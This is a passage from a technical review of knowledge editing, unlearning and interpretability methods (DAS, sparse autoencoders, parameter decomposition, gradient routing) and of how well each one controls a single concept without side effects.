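The high success rates in earlier work partly reflect how researchers measured success. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edits meant to correct models' wrong answers, using a benchmark built from three ordinary question-answering datasets. By the usual measures, six editing methods averaged about 96% success. When the models had to write out their own answers, the average on Llama 2 7B was 38.5%.

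The usual tests of edited models make the task easier in several ways. As the model answers, they supply the correct preceding words, so an early mistake can't lead to others. They cut the answer off at the length of the correct one and give credit for partial matches. They also tend to use the same prompt for editing and testing.

Cutting answers to the correct length made an especially large difference. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, 95.4% of answers were right when Yang and colleagues did this, but only 47.8% were right when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Some edited models kept repeating the new answer, and others went on to contradict it. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model answered that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

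Repeated editing did far more damage. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with the realistic test, where FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE put new facts in added memory:

| Method | Success, single edits | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers correct after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FT-M | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
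| WISE | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

ROME and MEMIT, which both locate facts before editing them, performed best on single edits and worst after 1,000 edits. GRACE preserved everything else but hardly ever produced the new answer. MEMIT did better when it inserted all the facts in one batch, but no method reached 30% for 1,000 edits at any batch size.

These results confirm and extend the decline that Gu and colleagues found. Older success rates should also be read more narrowly. The scores of Meng and colleagues show that the new answer became more likely than the old one, not that the model would reply correctly. The success above 96% that Hase and colleagues reported at nearly every layer has the same limit because it is also based on probability, so layers that score equally well might differ in how well the model writes a full answer. RippleEdits let models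 write their own answers, but it accepted any answer of up to 20 tokens that contained the right name, so its scores may be too high.

Yang and colleagues tested six methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and left out methods that put the new fact in the prompt. Newer editors and larger models may do better.

### Finding the mechanism of recall

Unlearning, which removes knowledge instead of replacing it, provides the best case for locating facts before changing them. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing uses the wrong criterion. It selects components with a large effect on the output, including those that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Changing those components can hide the fact while leaving it elsewhere in the model. They instead look for the earlier step, fact lookup, in which MLPs add information about the subject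 to the residual stream.

To locate this step for a set of athletes in three sports, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly. For other facts, they first found the components that extract the answer, then the MLPs that feed those components.

They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport. The main methods of locating facts had the same number of trainable parameters, so the comparison tested the location more than the size of the change. Three tests then checked whether the old fact was still there:

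- **Multiple choice.** Only the edits to fact lookup carried over well to multiple-choice questions. The model chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than with other locations.
- **Relearning.** Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to fact lookup.
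- **Probes.** After edits guided by causal tracing, probes in early layers could still identify the old sport almost perfectly. After edits to fact lookup, they did so much less often.

This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues. Both groups found causal tracing to be a poor guide to where to edit, and Guo and colleagues report that edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model. But Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether an edit produced the new answer, which edits at almost any location can do. The location mattered more when the edit also had to remove the old fact.

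The athlete results also support premise 3, because the researchers used probes, which only read, to find a good place to intervene. They chose the layers where information about the sport first appeared, not every layer where a probe could read it, which would have included most of the later ones. For control, knowing where a model computes a concept may be more useful than knowing where the concept is easiest to read.

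The advantage didn't appear in every test. Most locations worked about equally well for changing the sport of every basketball player, for example. In tests on CounterFact, the edited models relearned hardly any facts whichever location the researchers had used, so the researchers couldn't use relearning to distinguish the methods. They also had to analyze each set of facts manually to find the lookup step.

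Later studies disagree about how much location matters. *CLUE* (2025) reports that unlearning preserved other abilities significantly better when the method located the knowledge first than when it fine-tuned the model more broadly. Training fewer weights could help preserve those abilities even if the weights weren't the ones storing the knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) cites two studies, one by Hase and colleagues, in which success didn't depend on targeting the weights that a localisation method had selected.

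*LACUNA* also explains why the dispute is hard to settle. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers can only compare one localisation method with another. *LACUNA*'s testbed avoids this problem by fixing where a model will store certain knowledge before the model is trained on it. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats location as one piece of evidence for deciding which weights to update, and allows that decision to change during unlearning.

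The structure of the model may matter as well as the choice of weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. Under all three methods, models with more disentangled representations could forget the target knowledge with less damage to the rest.

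## Methods that train or select for separate control

Most methods so far look for units that represent concepts well, then test whether those units give control. Researchers can also make control a goal when they search for units, train a dictionary or train the model itself. Selecting latents by output score is a simple way to do this, but the score measures only the effect on the target concept. Researchers have checked only some of the more ambitious methods for effects on other concepts.

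### Finding units by intervention

Causal abstraction treats an explanation of a network as a simple algorithm whose steps should correspond to parts of the network. For example, an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers could have a variable for whether to carry the one. To test whether part of a network corresponds to this variable, researchers use an interchange intervention, the same kind of swap as in RAVEL, which gives that part the value it has on another input. In an example from *MIB*, 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 with the carry value from the other sum, it gets 32 instead of 42. If the network also answers 32 after the corresponding swap, this supports the claim that the swapped part represents the carry. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

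Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which did well on RAVEL, uses training to find the part to swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general version, in which an invertible matrix $W$ gives the activation new coordinates:

$$z = Wh, \qquad z' = \left(z^{\text{source}}_{1 \ldots k},\; z^{\text{base}}_{k+1 \ldots d}\right), \qquad h' = W^{-1}z'$$

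The first $k$ coordinates come from the source input and the rest from the base input. Training adjusts $W$, but not the model, until the swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. In the standard version, $W$ is a rotation.

This objective covers only the target. The multi-task version of Huang and colleagues adds a term for every other attribute:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{change}}(\text{target}) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(j)$$

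The first term trains for RAVEL's cause score, and the others train for its isolation score on the $m$ other attributes. Adding the isolation terms raised DAS's average score across RAVEL from 56.5% to 60.1% on entities not seen in training, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompts. Replacing the whole activation scored about 40%. Without the isolation terms, intervening on the subspace for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

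Multi-task DAS may not protect anything missing from its training examples, but DAS is still hard to outperform. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tested a newer method on a version of RAVEL in which half of the questions are about the attribute the swap is meant to change. The newer method scored below DAS in all six comparisons.

### Maps that fit almost anything

DAS with rotations often fails to find a variable. In *MIB*, its accuracy for the carry-the-one variable in Llama 3.1 8B was only 65% at the best layer. If the model represents the carry in a more complicated way, a more flexible map might find it. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map's flexibility, almost any network can be aligned with almost any algorithm for the task it solves.

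The proof's two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every possible answer has some activation that produces it. Under the first assumption, an activation identifies its input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer after any swap by itself, and select an activation that the network only has to convert into that answer.

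In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where earlier text names Kristi and Juana and the right answer is "Juana". With a flexible map, they reached 100% accuracy even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task, although the proof assumes that the network can. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, so the map had largely memorised the names. Linear maps came close to a perfect alignment only once the language model was fully trained, which suggests that they do measure something about the model.

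*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its importance. It argues that a network implements an algorithm if some map gives this kind of control, including the ability to change one variable without changing the others. But a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs or after further training. A contrived map is unlikely to help with that, because it doesn't reflect how the network works.

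This reply seems right, and it means the difficulty is with premise 5. A flexible map can give separate control on familiar inputs even if the network has no separate features, and the steering networks on AxBench may do this too. Failures like the one on new names would matter in practice.

Limiting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two directions that have nothing to do with each other in the model. Suppose an activation contains a number $g$, which is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, and a number $n$, which makes the next verb plural when it is positive. The model never uses $g$ to choose the verb. Now take the coordinates

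$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - 2g$$

For a singular male subject with $n = -1$, $z_2$ is 1. Swapping in $z_1$ from a sentence about a woman changes $g$ to 1 and leaves $z_2$ unchanged, so $n$ becomes $1 + 2 = 3$ and the verb becomes plural. The apparent rule that the model makes verbs plural for women comes only from the choice of coordinates. This resembles the effects through unused pathways described earlier, except that the model may normally use both directions, but not together.

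Sutter and colleagues found such a map for this absurd rule in Pythia-1B. They also found one for carrying the one in Llama 3.1 8B, by adding a linear adjustment in two dimensions to the usual rotation. The swaps then worked, but the model hardly needed those two dimensions. Removing them lowered its accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. (Later layers may have compensated for part of the loss.)

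A parasite feature works for changing a sum by ten, but it is misleading as evidence of how the model adds.

### Dictionaries trained on differences

An ordinary SAE comes with no proof that its latents are the model's concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give conditions under which a dictionary does recover them. Their sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) is one of the designs that Mueller and colleagues tested. It learns from pairs of texts, such as descriptions of a pretty pink round frame and an ugly grey round one. Subtracting one activation from the other removes what the texts share, here the shape and the object, and leaves

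$$\delta^z = A\,\delta^c$$

where $\delta^c$ lists how much each concept changed and the columns of $A$ are the concepts' directions. The SSAE reconstructs $\delta^z$ from as few latents as possible. Joshi and colleagues prove that its latents match the concepts, apart from order and scale, if:

- the model represents concepts linearly;
- no direction of a varying concept is a combination of the others, so there are at most as many varying concepts as dimensions;
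- the pairs cover every direction of change;
- for each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes to every other concept, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The SSAE must also have exactly one latent for each varying concept, and its limit on sparsity must equal the true average number of changes. Under these conditions, adding a latent's direction gives the activation of a text in which only that concept has changed, even if the directions overlap. This is a much stronger promise than ordinary SAEs offer. But few people know how many concepts vary in their data, and concepts such as tense jump between fixed values instead of varying continuously. (Joshi and colleagues mention that a weaker, more technical version of the last condition is enough.)

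The method did best where concepts were correlated. On one simple set of word pairs for Gemma 2 2B, it had an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.58 for Google's public SAE and 0.77 for a linear probe. On more realistic texts about refusing requests, it scored 0.62, about the same as the public SAE (0.61) and well below the probe (0.90).

To evaluate steering, Joshi and colleagues compared each latent's direction with the difference between two texts that differ in one concept. A direction that mixed in a second concept would score lower, so the comparison tests selectivity indirectly, but it doesn't show which other concepts change. Steering accuracy rose when they used more latents than there were varying concepts, even though MCC dropped substantially. This result doesn't fit well with the argument that steering is accurate because the concepts have been identified.

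In the direct test by Mueller and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the SSAE, SSAEs were less selective than Top-K SAEs in all four settings. On independence in Gemma, SSAEs did about as well as Top-K SAEs, averaging 0.50 and 0.72 compared with 0.43 and 0.76. The test sentences don't exactly meet the conditions of the proof, so these results don't refute it. But the sentences are much tidier than ordinary text, so the results suggest that the guarantee is fragile.

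### Adding units for named concepts

A dictionary may also lack a unit for the concept a user wants to control. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet images to train an SAE with 65,536 latents for CLIP, an image encoder. The SAE still lacked 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists made for ImageNet.

They scored how well each latent matched a concept and how well it steered LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. 18.8% of the latents were "high" on both, but "high" means above the average for this SAE, not good enough for some purpose. About 38.7% of latents were above average on interpretability and 43.9% on steering, so if the scores were unrelated, 17.0% would be above average on both, which is barely below the actual figure. As in language models, a latent's interpretability is only weakly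 related to how well it steers.

The concept bottleneck SAE keeps the roughly 30,000 latents with the best combined scores and adds new units for missing concepts that the user names. Training pushes the new units to restore the accuracy lost by pruning and to match an image classifier's predictions of which concepts are present. A third objective, meant to improve steering, passes the reconstructed activation back through the encoder and checks that the concepts can still be read from the result. This check doesn't use LLaVA, so it doesn't test steering itself.

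| Units | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New units | 0.323 | 0.231 |

The new units were the easiest to interpret but steered slightly worse than the retained latents. The gain in steering over the original SAE therefore came from removing poor latents, which Kulkarni and colleagues identified partly by their steering scores. The new units are still useful because they cover concepts that had no latent.

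None of this measures side effects. In the steering test, Kulkarni and colleagues show LLaVA a blank white image, ask it to name what the image shows in one word, and compare that word with the unit's label. Because the answer is only one word, the test can't detect whether steering also changed a second concept.

### Decomposing weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into parts. This suits knowledge editing, which also works on weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). A later version by Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

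$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

For each input $x$, a small network estimates how much each piece $c$ matters, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training multiplies every piece by a random factor between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. A piece with $g_c(x) = 0$ must therefore be removable, fully or partly, along with any other pieces that don't matter for that input. A penalty on the values $g_c(x)$ keeps the number of important pieces small.

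This loss consists largely of interventions, whereas an SAE's loss contains none. It makes a piece harmless to remove wherever the model doesn't need it. But it doesn't limit how many concepts can depend on the same piece, so removing the piece behind one fact could damage another. In these two papers, the methods recovered the mechanisms of toy models whose structure the researchers already knew, which is a sensible first test but far from showing that the methods can edit one fact in a language model.

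### Building separateness in during training

A developer who controls a model's training can try to decide in advance where it will store something. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues do this by masking gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change. For chosen training examples, only a chosen part of the network learns:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

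Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The mask $m(x)$ has one number for each weight, which is zero where the example $x$ should have no influence. To make knowledge removable, the method adds extra neurons, routes the examples about one subject to them during training, and deletes them afterwards. In small language models, this removed the ability to predict text on the subject and made it harder to relearn. It also worked when only some of the relevant examples were labeled, because related examples tended to use the same neurons once those neurons existed.

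Cloud and colleagues checked for side effects by measuring performance on the remaining text. The main drawback of their method is that someone has to choose the subject before training. The results are also sensitive to many settings, such as which examples to route and which part of the network to use.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron can interact with only a few others. This training doesn't need a list of subjects. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The model could still do the task after they removed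 everything else, but not after they removed the part itself. The part is therefore sufficient and necessary for that task, but other tasks could depend on it too. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability.

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, trains them with named concepts from the start. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how it labels the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and places a concept module just before the model's output. The module splits the final activation into three parts:

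$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part contains the named concepts, the second contains concepts that the model learns on its own, and the third contains whatever remains. The final step that computes the output scores is linear, so each part makes an exact, separate contribution to every score.

This design guarantees that effects on the next token are additive, so removing two concepts from the module changes the scores by the sum of their separate effects. The effects may still not be selective. The final activation of a model with 8 billion parameters typically has a few thousand dimensions, so 33,000 concept directions have to overlap, and removing one concept can lower the scores of words that belong to another.

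Guide Labs reports that its larger models separate concepts more cleanly, and that model size matters more for this than the amount of training text. Trends from small models also predicted the results for its 8-billion-parameter model fairly well. But the score measures how well the named concepts as a group are separated from the discovered ones as a group, so it could improve while formality and politeness, both named, remained as entangled as before. The post also reports no steering test. The results come from the company's own models and measures, and it has a commercial interest in the claim that interpretability improves with scale.

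### Which methods were tested on other concepts

| Method | Test on anything other than the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | Yes, on attributes it was trained to preserve | For cities, 89.8% of other attributes unchanged |
| SSAEs | Yes, by Mueller and colleagues | Mean selectivity of 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Concept bottleneck SAEs | No | — |
| Parameter decomposition | In toy models only | Known mechanisms recovered |
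| Gradient routing | Yes, on remaining text as a whole | Target removed, most other ability kept |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Not in the main tests, which remove parts and check the same task | — |
| Guide Labs' models | Not in its scaling study | — |

The method that explicitly trains against side effects gets the best result on named concepts. Its test is precise but covers only five other attributes of a city, so it would miss a change in the model's tone. Gradient routing is tested on all remaining text, which covers everything but can hide damage to something rare. If removing one subject raises the model's loss by 1 on a related subject that appears in one text in a thousand, the average loss rises by only 0.001. A convincing test of separate control would need both an average over ordinary text and separate scores for the concepts most closely related to the target, where side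 effects are most likely.
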